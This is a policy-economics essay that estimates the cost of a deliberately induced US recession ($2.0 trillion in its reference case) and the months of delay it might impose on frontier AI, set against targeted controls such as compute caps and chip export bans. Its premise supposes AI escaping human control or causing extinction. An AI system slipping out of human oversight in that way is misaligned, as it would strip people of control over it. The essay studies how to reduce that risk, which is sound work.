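# Economy-Wide Slowdowns and Targeted Controls as Ways to Reduce AI Risk

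## What is being compared

A country could slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by slowing its whole economy or by restricting only AI. An *economy-wide slowdown* is a fall in total output and spending that general policy causes and that affects AI only as part of the wider economy. For example, a country could raise interest rates until a recession began, which would leave AI companies, like other companies, with less money to spend. A *targeted control* is a legal limit, tax, licence or trade restriction that applies to AI models, AI computing power or AI chips. Examples include limits on the computing power that companies may use, licence requirements for new models, and bans on exporting the chips that models run on.

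The risk at issue is a catastrophe in which humans irreversibly lose control over AI or AI causes human extinction. Economy-wide slowdowns and targeted controls would both reduce this risk, if at all, by delaying a given level of AI capability by some months, giving researchers and governments more time to prepare.

### Where the question comes from

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) suggested that slower growth would leave more time to work out how to build "friendly AI" (FAI). People who worry about AI have argued over the idea online ever since. In a later forum thread, somebody asked how harmful AI progress would have to be before slowing progress in general became worthwhile. One commenter answered that a general slowdown of the economy and technology would be good for anyone who puts the survival of the species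 first, but that there were better things to work on unless somebody had an effective plan for bringing one about. Another said there need not be any such threshold, because further growth would do no harm if countries agreed not to build dangerous AI and could enforce the agreement.

No government recommends a recession as a way to reduce AI risk, and no published economic study appears to either. The comparison is still useful because anyone who favors slower growth because it delays AI has implicitly accepted some of the harm a recession causes, and should know roughly how much. Opponents of targeted controls also say that the controls would cause a recession anyway.

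For years AI safety researchers gave little thought to deliberately slowing AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people who thought AI might kill everyone would spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed the option of not building the dangerous kind. Grace had no firm view on whether any particular step was wise, but argued that slowing AI deserved serious thought, and her first guess was that it was probably a good idea.

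Grace spends much of the essay arguing that restraint in developing technology is ordinary. By Grace's account, the US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Human cloning and geoengineering have also advanced much more slowly than they could have.

Grace uses a small game to answer the worry that a less careful rival would win the race. Two players each choose whether to build, and a player who builds loses one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of doom, in which everyone loses ten units; otherwise a lone builder takes ten units from the other player. A player who builds alone loses one unit on average, while neither player loses anything if both hold off. A player who holds off while the other builds loses ten units on average, but would lose only six by building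 too. So each player's best move is to copy the other, and mutual restraint is as stable as a race.

The result is sensitive to the numbers, which Grace admits are made up. With the same payoffs, building alone beats mutual restraint once the chance of doom is below 45%, and Grace puts the median estimate among machine-learning researchers at only 5 to 10%. But extinction is surely worse than ten times the cost of building. If it is counted as a loss of 1,000 units, the threshold falls to about 0.9%. The game shows that a race is not inevitable, which is all Grace intended it to show.

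Grace counts a general fall in AI funding as one form of slowing down, and a recession might well cause such a fall. But the essay's list of ways to slow AI, which ranges from persuading researchers to cutting the supply of computing power through trade rules, does not include a weaker economy.

### Recessions, and how a central bank can cause one

Gross domestic product (GDP) is "the nation's output of goods and services" (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Statisticians usually report its growth after inflation and at an annual rate, which is how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first estimated growth of 3.4% for the third quarter of 2026 (*GDP Price Index*, 2026). *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports the later revision. Growth has averaged 3.1%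 since 1947.

Trend output is the level GDP would reach if it stayed on its long-run path. It is a better baseline for measuring losses than the previous year's GDP, because an economy that doesn't grow for a year has lost the growth it would otherwise have had. The estimates of cost and delay assume a *reference recession* in which US output is 4% below trend for one year and 2% below trend the next, for a total loss of 6% of one year's GDP.

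The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research body, decides when US recessions began and ended. Its *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as "a significant decline in economic activity that is spread across the economy" and lasts more than a few months. A very deep decline can count even if it is short, as in 2020, when the recession lasted two months. Newspapers often use a simpler rule, two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, which the 2001 recession did not meet.

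The NBER considers a recession over once economic activity starts to rise again, no matter how low it has fallen. The recession that began in December 2007 ended in June 2009, but the number of jobs on company payrolls did not pass its old peak until May 2014. The unemployment rate, the share of people working or looking for work who have no job, had started rising by the time that recession began and peaked four months after it ended.

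A central bank can cause all this by making borrowing more expensive. In the United States, the Federal Reserve (the Fed) does this, and its *Monetary Policy* describes the steps. The Fed chooses a target for the federal funds rate, which banks pay to borrow from one another overnight. It steers that rate by changing the interest it pays on money that banks keep at the Fed. This works because a bank is unlikely to lend for less than it can earn there. Rates on short-term loans, credit lines and floating-rate mortgages follow quickly. Longer-term rates depend more on what people expect the Fed to do next.

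When interest rates rise, households put off buying houses and cars, and businesses drop projects that no longer cover the cost of the loan. Share prices also tend to fall, so shareholders feel poorer and spend less. Firms then sell less and need fewer workers. The Federal Reserve cautions that these links are neither direct nor immediate.

The clearest American example is the recession of July 1981 to November 1982. According to Sablik's *Recession of 1981-82*, the Fed under Paul Volcker let the federal funds rate approach 20% to bring down inflation, and kept to this policy while Congress called for relief. Inflation was 11% in June 1979 and 5% by October 1982. Unemployment rose from 7.4% to nearly 11%. The job losses were uneven because high rates hurt industries that depend on credit. Goods producers employed 30% of workers but suffered 90% of the job losses in 1982.

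The Fed does not set rates with AI risk in mind; its legal mandate covers employment, prices and long-term interest rates. It was raising rates in late 2026, and AI came into the discussion as a source of inflation. In November the policy rate was 3.75% to 4%, and two officials had raised the possibility of a half-point increase, according to *Fed Officials Consider Bigger December Rate Hike* (International Business Times, 2026). *What a wobbling stock market means for Fed rate hikes* (Irwin, 2026) reports that unsteady AI investment is now also a factor in the decision.

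### Why AI depends on money and chips

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, needs enormous amounts of compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test and run their models. Compute comes from specialised chips in data centres. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, describes the industry as a stack. Deployment, where customers use finished models, is at the top. Below it are the training runs that produce the models, then the research and development behind them, and finally the chips and data centres. The final training run takes only about a tenth of the compute that a company uses for research and development, though that figure rests mainly on one estimate for one company in one year. The rest is used for experiments, failed runs and similar work, which produce most improvements in method.

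AI development costs money, much of which comes from outside investors and customers. Revenue attracts investment, investment pays for compute and research, and better models bring in more revenue. An economy-wide slowdown would affect this loop by making customers poorer and capital more expensive. Targeted controls can act on chips directly. Because chips are physical objects, officials can stop them at a border or count them in a building, which they can't do with an idea for a better training method.

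### From blunt measures to narrow ones

The available measures differ mainly in how much they hit besides frontier AI. This is a rough ordering, from the bluntest down.

| Measure | What it acts on | What else it hits |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates or general tax rises | Borrowing and spending of every kind | The whole economy |
| Broad tariffs | Most imports | Shoppers, and manufacturers that use foreign parts |
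| Chip tariffs | Imported chips | Makers and buyers of cars, phones and other electronics |
| Data-centre moratorium | New buildings for computing | Everyday uses of AI, scientific computing, cloud services |
| Cap on research or training compute | The largest AI developers | Customers who would have used the next model |
| Licence for a single model | One model's training or release | That model's users |
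| Export controls on AI chips | Sales of advanced chips to certain countries | Chipmakers' foreign income |

Export controls are hard to place on the scale. They cover few products, but they slow only buyers abroad, not frontier AI development at home.

A measure that applies only to AI can also be blunt. felipecalerof objects to data-centre moratoria because they restrict the use of existing models as much as the training of new ones, and because they cover specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which has scientific value and carries little risk. A flat tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, is similarly blunt because it applies equally to all models, although most of the catastrophic risk comes from the most capable ones.

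How much bluntness matters is open to dispute. Grace argues that even ignorant regulation would probably slow AI, because there are many more ways to make something work badly than to make it work well. If that is right, bluntness adds to a measure's drawbacks but doesn't stop it from slowing AI.

But Grace was writing about measures at least loosely related to AI, and interest rates are much further removed from it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 US investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, while investment in housing fell by 3.3%. Rainey attributes the fall in housing to data centres crowding out home building, and Wiseman attributes it to high mortgage rates; both could be true. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton also expects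 any further tightening to affect housing most. *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an AI boom that the Fed "can't cool".

One reason to expect this pattern is that higher interest rates stop projects that were barely worth borrowing for, while a company that expects huge returns from its next model will pay the extra interest. One quarter at rates below 4% doesn't establish what would happen at 10% or 20%.

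### A chain of five estimates

To compare a recession with, say, a cap on training compute, one needs an estimate of each of these:

1. the cost of the measure, in lost output and jobs;
2. the delay, in months;
3. the risk removed by each month of delay;
4. how easily a government can undo the measure;
5. the chance that anyone adopts it.

Multiplying the second and third estimates gives the reduction in risk. If a measure delays frontier AI by six months, and each month of delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points (an invented figure), the measure lowers it by 0.6 points, which then has to be weighed against the cost. The fourth estimate matters because the first three may be wrong, and some measures are harder to undo than others. A government can repeal a cap in a day, but the payroll jobs lost after 2007 took years to come back. The fifth estimate scales the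 expected effects of the measure, since a measure that nobody adopts removes no risk.

The estimates vary widely in quality. Economists can measure the first from many past recessions, but nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so every number for the third rests on assumptions.

A measure can do well at one link and fail at another. After GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more capable models. Such a pause does well at causing delay, at least at first, but felipecalerof questions how much the delay is worth. He or she argues that safety work is most useful in a "critical window", when models are close enough to a dangerous capability for researchers to run informative experiments but have not yet reached it.

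Suppose the window opens in two years and models will take twelve months to pass through it. A pause today would delay the window by six months without lengthening it, and could even shorten it. Chips and methods would keep improving during the pause, and this unused progress, known as an overhang, would let companies train much stronger models for the same money once the pause ended. Capability would then rise faster than it would have without the pause. A slowly rising cap that stayed in force while models passed through the window would provide more useful time.

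Whether the pause really fails depends on how valuable the months before the window are. Grace thinks extra time is worth a lot whenever it comes, because a year's delay provides eight billion person-years, only a small fraction of which has to go on something useful, and because politics and public opinion can change a good deal in a year. felipecalerof would rather save the slowdown for later. If that is right, a recession looks worse than a pause because it is so hard to time. The Fed's rate rises work with a lag, and the NBER has taken between four and twelve months to announce that a recession had begun. A central bank would struggle to time a recession to match a window whose dates nobody knows.

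## What a deliberate recession would cost

Economists' estimates of the cost of booms and recessions range from 0.05% of consumption to about 15%. They differ mainly because some economists assume that booms make up for recessions, while others treat recessions as a pure loss and so arrive at much higher figures. A recession that a government caused to slow AI would come with no matching boom, so the best-known estimate, which is also the smallest, is the wrong one to use.

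### Lucas's calculation

In *Macroeconomic Priorities*, a 2003 address to the American Economic Association, Lucas imagined a consumer whose spending grows along a steady trend but varies randomly around it. He asked how much the consumer would give up every year to remove this variation while keeping the same average.

The consumer would pay something, because a bad year hurts more than an equally good year helps. Economists measure the strength of this effect with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. At γ = 1, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. If the logarithm of consumption is normally distributed around its trend with standard deviation σ, nearly everything else in the algebra cancels, and the share of consumption the consumer would give up is roughly

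½ × γ × σ²

From 1947 to 2001, US consumption per person had a standard deviation of 0.032 around its trend, so it was typically about 3% above or below. With γ = 1, the formula gives 0.05% of consumption. Even applied to all of GDP, that percentage is less than $50 a year per American. Lucas's original 1987 calculation gave only 0.008%, according to Barlevy (2005).

The number is so small because good years almost cancel bad ones. Suppose someone consumes 3.2% more than the trend in one year and 3.2% less in the next. On the logarithmic scale, the good year adds 0.0315 and the bad year subtracts 0.0325, so the average loss over the two years is the same 0.0005.

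Many of Lucas's critics argued that γ should be higher. Values up to 4 are common in economics, and 4 would raise the cost to 0.2%. Thomas Tallarini needed a γ of about 100 to explain why shares have paid so much more than bonds, and that value makes fluctuations cost 10% of consumption. Lucas answered that nobody has found such extreme caution anywhere else, for example in the insurance deductibles people choose or in the extra pay they demand for jobs with unsteady earnings. That seems right, but γ is the less important problem when estimating the cost of a deliberate recession.

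### A slump without a boom

Lucas's consumer has the same average consumption with or without fluctuations. A central bank that caused a recession would lower the average.

By Lucas's own method, the reference recession costs about 6.1% of one year's consumption. This assumes that consumption falls in line with output, to 4% below trend in the first year and 2% below in the second, which gives losses of 0.0408 and 0.0202 on the logarithmic scale. The missing consumption accounts for 6.0 points of the total, and risk aversion adds only 0.1. With γ = 4, the total is still only 6.4%.

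Lucas's consumer pays 0.05% every year, so to compare the two figures, the one-time loss from a recession has to be spread over all future years. At an interest rate of 5%, losing 6.1% of one year's consumption is about as bad as losing 0.3% every year forever. A single, fairly ordinary recession therefore costs about six times as much as Lucas's consumer would pay to abolish all fluctuations permanently.

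Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson (2019), in *A Plucking Model of Business Cycles*, did not find that longer expansions led to worse recessions in US unemployment data since 1948. The three longest expansions in their data before the 2010s ended in relatively mild recessions. This is evidence against the theory that long expansions make the next recession worse by building up weak firms and badly matched jobs, which could be used to argue that a deliberate recession would merely replace one that was coming anyway. Galí, Gertler and López-Salido (2007), in *Markups Gaps and the Welfare Costs of Business Cycles*, measured how inefficiently the economy uses labor over time. They found modest costs on average, but significant losses in major recessions even after subtracting the gains from the preceding boom.

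### Estimates that let recessions lower the average

Milton Friedman compared the economy to a string stretched along the underside of a board, where the board represents the most the economy can produce. Now and then something plucks the string down, and it springs back to the board but never above it.

If Friedman was right, a deep recession should lead to a large recovery, but the size of an expansion should not predict the size of the next recession. Dupraz and colleagues found both patterns. For each percentage point that unemployment rose in a contraction, it fell by about 1.1 points in the expansion that followed. The data cover only about ten business cycles, but the difference between the two results is large.

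The economists' explanation is that employers readily raise wages in good times but rarely cut them in bad times. In bad times, wages therefore stay too high for some jobs to be worth keeping, and employers lay people off or stop hiring. As a result, unemployment rises far above its normal level in bad times but cannot fall far below it in good times. It also rises faster than it falls, climbing 1.9 percentage points a year in contractions and dropping 0.9 points a year in expansions. The economists attribute this difference partly to laid-off workers going through several short-lived jobs before they find a stable one.

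In this model, removing all economy-wide shocks cuts average unemployment from 5.7% to 3.8%. The gain is worth 0.65% of consumption if people enjoy all their time out of work as leisure, and 1.20% if they enjoy it no more than working. That is 13 to 24 times Lucas's figure. The damage also grows faster than the shocks do, which counts against adding a deliberate recession to the ones that happen anyway. Making shocks 50% larger raises average unemployment by 2.7 points, while removing them lowers it by only 1.9.

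At the top of the range, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2024), in *Disasters Everywhere*, use records from advanced economies going back to 1870 to estimate that households would give up about 15% of their consumption to avoid business cycles, even with low risk aversion. Very bad years are much more common than a normal distribution would predict, and this is true of ordinary peacetime recessions, which they call "mini-disasters", as well as of wars and depressions.

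All three estimates are for abolishing fluctuations forever, so they need converting before anyone can compare them with one recession. A crude way is to multiply by the length of a business cycle, which averages seven years according to *A plucking model of business cycles* (2025), the journal version of the paper by Dupraz and colleagues. (The abstract of that version no longer mentions welfare gains; the figures of 0.65% and 1.20% are from the 2021 revision.)

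| Estimate | Cost of all fluctuations, as a share of consumption every year | Cost per seven-year cycle, as a share of one year's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas | 0.05% | 0.35% |
| Dupraz and colleagues | 0.65% to 1.20% | 4.6% to 8.4% |
| Jordà and colleagues | 15% | 105% |

The reference recession, at about 6%, falls inside the range from the plucking model. This is some reassurance that the assumed size is sensible.

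The last row is much harder to reconcile with it. A dip that ends after two years can't cost a whole year's consumption. To cost that much, a recession would probably have to keep consumption below its old path for a very long time. Economists disagree about how often recessions permanently lower output, but if recessions usually do, 6% is far too low.

### The reference recession in dollars

US GDP ran at about $33.1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), which revised growth before inflation adjustment from 5.6% to 6.2%. Another quarter of growth at that rate would bring GDP to nearly $33.6 trillion. The Census Bureau estimated the population at 341.8 million in July 2025, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *U.S. Population Growth Slows in 2025*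 (2026).

Six percent of $33.6 trillion is about $2.0 trillion, or $5,900 per resident. Using third-quarter GDP instead gives $5,800 per resident, so the choice of quarter hardly matters. The assumed size of the recession matters much more, because the cost rises almost in proportion to it.

### Who would pay

Nobody would actually lose $5,900. Most people would keep their jobs and lose rather little, while a minority would lose a great deal.

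By Okun's law, a rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of unemployment goes with about 2% less output. So in the first year of the reference recession, unemployment would be about two points higher than otherwise. In a labor force of around 170 million, that is over three million more people out of work at any one time.

Many workers who lost their jobs would still be earning less long after the recession ended. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, followed workers through Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. Men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs when national unemployment was below 6% lost, on average, the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings over the next 20 years. Men laid off when unemployment was above 8% lost 2.8 years' worth. Both figures discount later losses at 5% a year. For a man who had earned $60,000 a year, the losses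 come to $84,000 and $168,000.

The NBER paper *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss* covers men under 50 who had been with their employer for at least three years, so its results may not carry over to women, older workers or people who change jobs often. The figure of 2.8 years also does not apply to the reference recession. If unemployment started at 4%, a two-point rise would take it to 6%, and the typical loss would probably fall between the two loss figures.

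A recession also hurts people who would have lost their jobs anyway, since they have to look for work in a worse market. But adding all their losses to the $2.0 trillion would overstate the total, because some of the lost pay is output already counted in that figure and some reflects good jobs going to other people. The losses most likely to be missing from the $2.0 trillion are those that continue after the second year.

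Standard economic models have trouble reproducing losses this large. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* restates Davis and von Wachter's results as losses of 11.0% in the present value of earnings for workers displaced in expansions and 18.6% for those displaced in recessions. The best of the models that Davis and von Wachter tested gives losses of only 2.4% and 2.7%. An economist who uses such a model to estimate the cost of a recession will miss most of the harm to displaced workers.

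Risk aversion made little difference when everyone lost the same share, but it becomes important when losses are uneven. Suppose total consumption falls by 4%, but a tenth of the population bears the whole loss, each losing 40%. With γ = 1, the harm is equivalent to a loss of 5.1% shared by everyone, compared with 4.1% if the loss had been shared. With γ = 4, it is 12%, compared with 4.3%. In practice, savings, unemployment insurance and working spouses reduce the fall in people's consumption, so 40% is an extreme case.

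Lucas took this objection seriously. He discusses a model by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith in which removing business cycles brings an average gain of only 0.1% of consumption, but unemployed people with little wealth gain 4%. The very rich also gain, by up to 2%, perhaps because people save less when the economy is safer, which raises interest rates. Many households in the middle lose. In a different model, by Kjetil Storesletten and colleagues, bad times also make each worker's own earnings riskier, with effects that last for much of a career. The average gain is then 0.6% with γ = 2 and 2.5% with γ = 4. Lucas thought that even accepting this view would raise the estimates only about fivefold, but that would turn 0.05% into about 0.25%, which is far from negligible.

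A parent's job loss can also harm children. The Scholars Strategy Network's *The Human Downsides of Job Loss in Good Times and Bad* reports that children are more likely to repeat a grade in the years after the family's main earner loses a job. In Canada, children who were 11 to 14 when their fathers lost a job earned 9% less as young adults than other children.

A government could compensate the people who lost their jobs, and would have a strong obligation to if it had caused the recession on purpose. But generous benefits would keep up the spending that the recession is supposed to reduce. The central bank would have to raise rates further to get the same slowdown, and other people would lose their jobs as a result.

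### Fewer deaths

Recessions also appear to reduce deaths, which would offset some of their cost. In *Lives vs. Livelihoods*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2024) compared parts of the United States that the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 hit hard with parts it hit less. They estimate that a rise in unemployment on the scale of that recession lowers the annual age-adjusted death rate by 2.3%, and that the effect lasts at least ten years.

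Finkelstein and colleagues attribute the health benefit mainly to the side effects of lower economic activity rather than to job loss itself. Cleaner air appears to be an important side effect. A laid-off worker could easily be worse off in every way while an elderly neighbor lives longer because there is less pollution. Death rates fell by a similar percentage at all ages, so older people, who have the highest death rates, account for about three-quarters of the total reduction. The benefits also went mostly to the half of the population with no more than a high school education.

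Unemployment rose by roughly five points in the Great Recession, so a two-point rise might lower the death rate by about two-fifths as much, or 0.9%. About three million Americans die each year, so this would mean about 27,000 fewer deaths a year. Economists usually price avoided deaths using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people are willing to pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. At $10 million each, a round number in the range that US regulators use, the avoided deaths would be worth $270 billion a year. At that rate, they would offset the entire $2.0 trillion cost in between seven and eight years.

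This should make people suspicious, since it implies that governments ought to cause recessions whether or not AI is dangerous. One problem is that most of the people whose deaths a recession delays are old, and they gain fewer years than the $10 million figure assumes. The ten-year effect also followed a much deeper recession, and the effect of a milder one may not be proportionally smaller. And comparing places can't detect anything that affected the whole country equally. Finkelstein and colleagues did the calculation more carefully by adding deaths to a standard economic model. This substantially lowered the estimated cost of recessions, and suggested that they might even be a net benefit for older people.

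So an estimate of the cost that includes mortality should be lower than one that ignores it, perhaps a lot lower. That doesn't make a recession a sensible way to save lives. If much of the benefit comes from cleaner air, a government could regulate air pollution and let people keep their jobs.

### The Volcker disinflation

The recession of 1981 and 1982, under Paul Volcker, is the best historical example of a recession that policymakers knowingly accepted. It followed a shorter recession, from January to July 1980. Dupraz and colleagues treat the two as one long contraction because unemployment fell by only 0.6 percentage points between them. By their dating, unemployment began to rise in May 1979 and peaked in November 1982, three and a half years later.

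Economists summarize the cost of an episode like this with the sacrifice ratio, the output lost for each point of inflation removed. Under Volcker, inflation fell by about six points, and during the second recession unemployment rose by about 3.5 points over 16 months. If unemployment rose steadily and fell just as fast, it averaged 1.75 points above its starting level over 32 months. Okun's law then implies a loss of about 9% of one year's GDP, or 1.5% for each point of inflation. If unemployment had instead fallen at the average postwar speed of 0.9 points a year, the loss would have been about 18%, or 3% per point.

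The recovery was quick, which supports the lower figure. But unemployment was already high when the second recession began, and counting from 1979 would add to the total. A range of 1.5% to 3% is about as precise as this method allows.

Even at the low end, Volcker's recession cost 50% more than the reference recession. A loss of 9% to 18% of today's GDP would be $3 trillion to $6 trillion. Volcker wasn't aiming for a particular loss of output, but a central bank that was would be using the same crude tool and could easily cause a much deeper recession than it wanted.

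Volcker's recession also brought a lasting benefit in lower inflation. Lucas estimated that cutting inflation from 10% to zero is worth 1% of income every year. In proportion, Volcker's six-point cut would be worth 0.6% a year. At an interest rate of 5%, a permanent gain of that size is worth 12% of one year's income. This is within the range of the cost, so on these rough numbers the benefit about equaled the cost, though only over decades.

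A recession aimed at AI might not bring the same benefit, because there is much less inflation to remove. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 2.1% in the third quarter of 2026, or 2.5% without food and energy, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. If the sacrifice ratio of the 1980s still held, losing 6% of a year's GDP would lower inflation by two to four percentage points, to around zero or below.

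Some of that might be welcome when the Fed is already raising rates to fight inflation. But very low inflation causes problems when employers are reluctant to cut wages, because they then rely on rising prices to reduce real wages. In the model by Dupraz and colleagues, lowering the inflation target from 2% to 1% raises average unemployment by 2.3 percentage points. The Fed would have to bring inflation back up afterwards to avoid that rise in unemployment.

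### Poorer countries

The $2.0 trillion covers only the United States. In a US recession, Americans also buy less from abroad, and higher US interest rates make borrowing dollars more expensive for everyone else. The dollar tends to rise as well, which makes dollar debts harder to repay for governments that collect taxes in their own currencies.

Suppose a country owes dollar debts worth 40% of its GDP, at interest rates that move with American ones. If US rates rise by five points, it owes an extra 2% of GDP in interest each year, on top of any exports it loses. Something like this happened under Volcker. Latin American governments had borrowed heavily in dollars at floating rates during the 1970s. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up its payments, and a debt crisis spread through much of the region and held back its growth for most of the decade. More governments can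 now borrow in their own currencies, but many of the poorest still can't.

A dollar figure also understates how much such losses harm the people who bear them. On the logarithmic scale that Lucas used, the harm from losing a dollar is inversely proportional to a person's consumption. For someone who consumes a twentieth as much as the average American, losing $295 is as bad as losing $5,900 would be for the American.

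## How much a recession would slow AI

A recession would delay frontier AI only if AI companies invested less, ended up with less compute as a result, and then improved their models more slowly. The reference recession could delay it by two weeks to a year, depending on the assumptions. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about investment, because the AI industry includes both large firms, which barely cut their research when interest rates rise, and start-ups, whose funding collapses.

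### From interest rates to investment

Firms do less research in recessions, even though moving staff from production to the laboratory loses them few sales at such times. Barlevy argued in 2007 that this is because rivals soon copy a new product, so a firm prefers to launch it in a boom, when a short lead is worth the most.

Ma and Zimmermann (2023), in *Monetary Policy and Innovation*, estimated how much interest rates matter. They used changes in the federal funds rate between 1969 and 2007 that economic conditions at the time do not explain, which helps to separate the effect of a rate rise from the effect of whatever prompted it. After a rise of one percentage point:

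- investment in intellectual property, which includes research and development (R&D), fell by about 1% within two years;
- R&D at listed companies fell by about 3% after two to three years;
- venture capital, the money that specialist funds put into young companies, fell by as much as 25% over one to three years;
- patents in important technologies fell by up to 9% after two to four years.

The venture capital figure is imprecise because the historical data are noisy. A tax increase of 1% of GDP had about the same effect as a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates, so general tax rises would probably harm research about as much as rate rises would.

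Weaker demand and scarcer funding both seem to play a part. Patents fell even at large listed companies, which can usually pay for their own research, so weaker demand is the more likely cause there. Funding also fell for early-stage start-ups. Many of them had nothing to sell yet, which suggests that investors had become more wary of risk.

A one-point rise would probably not cause the reference recession. Suppose it took five points, though the number could easily be three or eight. If the effects added up, R&D would fall by 5% to 15%. Five 25% cuts to venture capital would add up to an impossible 125%, so they have to be compounded, which would leave about 24% of the original amount.

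Recent American figures suggest that high interest rates would reduce most other investment before they reduced investment in AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. All other private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, a drop worth about $235 billion a year at today's GDP. Over the past year, spending on building factories fell by 22% after adjusting for construction costs, and spending on offices and warehouses fell by 13%. Interest rates may not be the main cause, since data centres also compete with other projects for electricians and power equipment, and offices have had problems of their own since the pandemic.

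Still, chips should be less sensitive to interest rates than buildings are. Chips become outdated within perhaps five years, so most of the yearly cost of owning them is their loss of value rather than interest. If the interest rate goes from 5% to 10%, yearly payments on a five-year loan rise by 14%, while payments on a thirty-year mortgage rise by 63%.

High interest rates would cause more trouble for neoclouds, which are smaller firms, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that borrow heavily to build data centres and rent out the computing power. By autumn 2026 higher rates had already made it harder for them to raise money, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), and in November the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon can draw on large profits from other businesses. For them, a recession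 might even make data centres cheaper to build, because fewer other projects would compete for the same workers and equipment.

### From investment to compute

In a recession, companies keep the chips they already own. If they invest less, their total compute still grows, but by less than they planned.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and plans to double that every seven months, roughly as fast as OpenAI's research compute grew from 2018 to 2025. After two years it would have 1,077 units, so it must buy 977. If it buys 15% fewer, it ends up with 930 units, or 14% less than planned. At its usual rate of growth, the company would make up that shortfall in about a month and a half.

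The company would have to buy 77% fewer units than planned to halve the growth rate of its compute for two years, so that compute doubles only every fourteen months. Slowing growth by a tenth would take a 23% cut. These figures ignore old chips that the company retires. A given shortfall takes longer to make up when growth is slower. If compute were doubling only once a year, making up a 14% shortfall would take two and a half months.

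Companies order chips and start building data centers well before they can use them, so most of the compute that arrives in the first year of a recession would come from decisions made before it began. A short recession could end before it had much effect on training.

### From compute to capability

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that more training compute still makes models better. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute shortage would delay progress. It measures progress by the time horizon, a statistic from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven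 months.

Call the time horizon Y, training compute C, and the quality of training methods A. Methods that are twice as good have the same effect as twice the compute, so Y depends on A × C. If a 1% rise in A × C lengthens the time horizon by k%, then

growth of Y = k × (growth of C + growth of A)

Methods improve because researchers run experiments, which use compute of their own, E. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard formula from the economics of growth, in which the percentage rate of improvement in methods is proportional to

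E^λ ÷ A^β

Here λ reflects how much additional experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experimental compute grows quickly, this fraction rises and methods improve faster. But better methods also raise A, which pulls the fraction back down. The rate of improvement settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

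Now suppose that training compute and experimental compute both grow at the same rate as total research compute, R. Substituting into the first equation gives

growth of Y = k × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R

The time horizon and research compute have both grown at steady rates, so k must have been steady too. If it stays steady, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of research compute, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth. Whitfill and colleagues estimate k at 0.454 and use 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. With these values, the time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute, which fits OpenAI's record, where the two grew at nearly the same rate.

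The researchers used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether k is constant. Models within a family share the same methods but differ in training compute, so if k is constant, plotting the time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute.

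The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families, and the line flattens somewhat at the top. The researchers also inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. The test covers only k, so it can't show whether experiments improve methods as the formula assumes, which is the part that matters most if AI begins to do research.

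Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. A two-year recession would not cause delays like these, since compute growth could return to its old rate afterwards.

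### Two cases for the reference recession

If compute growth slows by some fraction for 24 months and then returns to its old rate, the delay is that fraction of 24 months. Halving growth causes a 12-month delay, and slowing it by a tenth causes a 2.4-month delay. Since the reference recession costs $2.0 trillion, each month of delay costs about $170 billion in the first case and over $800 billion in the second.

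The table also includes two milder cases, in which chip purchases fall by 5% or 15%. R&D might fall by the same amounts after interest rates rise by five percentage points.

| What happens for two years | Cut in planned chip purchases | Delay | Cost per month of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth halves | 77% | 12 months | $170 billion |
| Compute growth slows by a tenth | 23% | 2.4 months | Over $800 billion |
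| Purchases fall like R&D (high estimate) | 15% | 1.5 months | Over $1.3 trillion |
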